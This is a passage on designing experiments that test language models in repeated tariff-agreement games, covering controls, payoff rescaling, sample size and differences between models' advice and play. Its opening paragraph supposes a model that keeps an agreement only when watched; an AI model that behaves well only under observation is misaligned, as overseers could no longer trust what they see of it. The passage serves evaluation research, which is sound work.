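A model might also keep the agreement in public just because it behaves better when watched. The experimenter could test this by adding a version where the new partner sees the record but ignores it. In that version, with a 0.25 chance of another round, a far-sighted model should breach again.

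Testing models as both players and advisers matters because their judgement and actions can differ. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which players contribute to prevent a shared loss. Most models contributed about the same amount whatever the risk, even when there was none. Yet when the researchers asked separately which choice was better, several models answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed. Such a model might seem far-sighted when it gives advice, even if it only seems agreeable when it plays.

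The experimenter should also guard against the faults described above by using neutral action names, varying their order, and repeating the game with less familiar payoffs. Doubling each payoff and adding 1 gives 11, 7, 3 and 1, which leaves every prediction unchanged. A control game where keeping the tariff low always gives the higher payoff would identify models that breach regardless of the payoffs. The software should mark missing answers as missing. With 100 independent runs in each cell, the margin of error for a breach rate would be at most about 10 percentage points.

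The prompt states how everyone will respond, so these eight cells cannot show whether an adviser would think of later losses unprompted. Testing that would still require versions of the steel question that don't state the responses.
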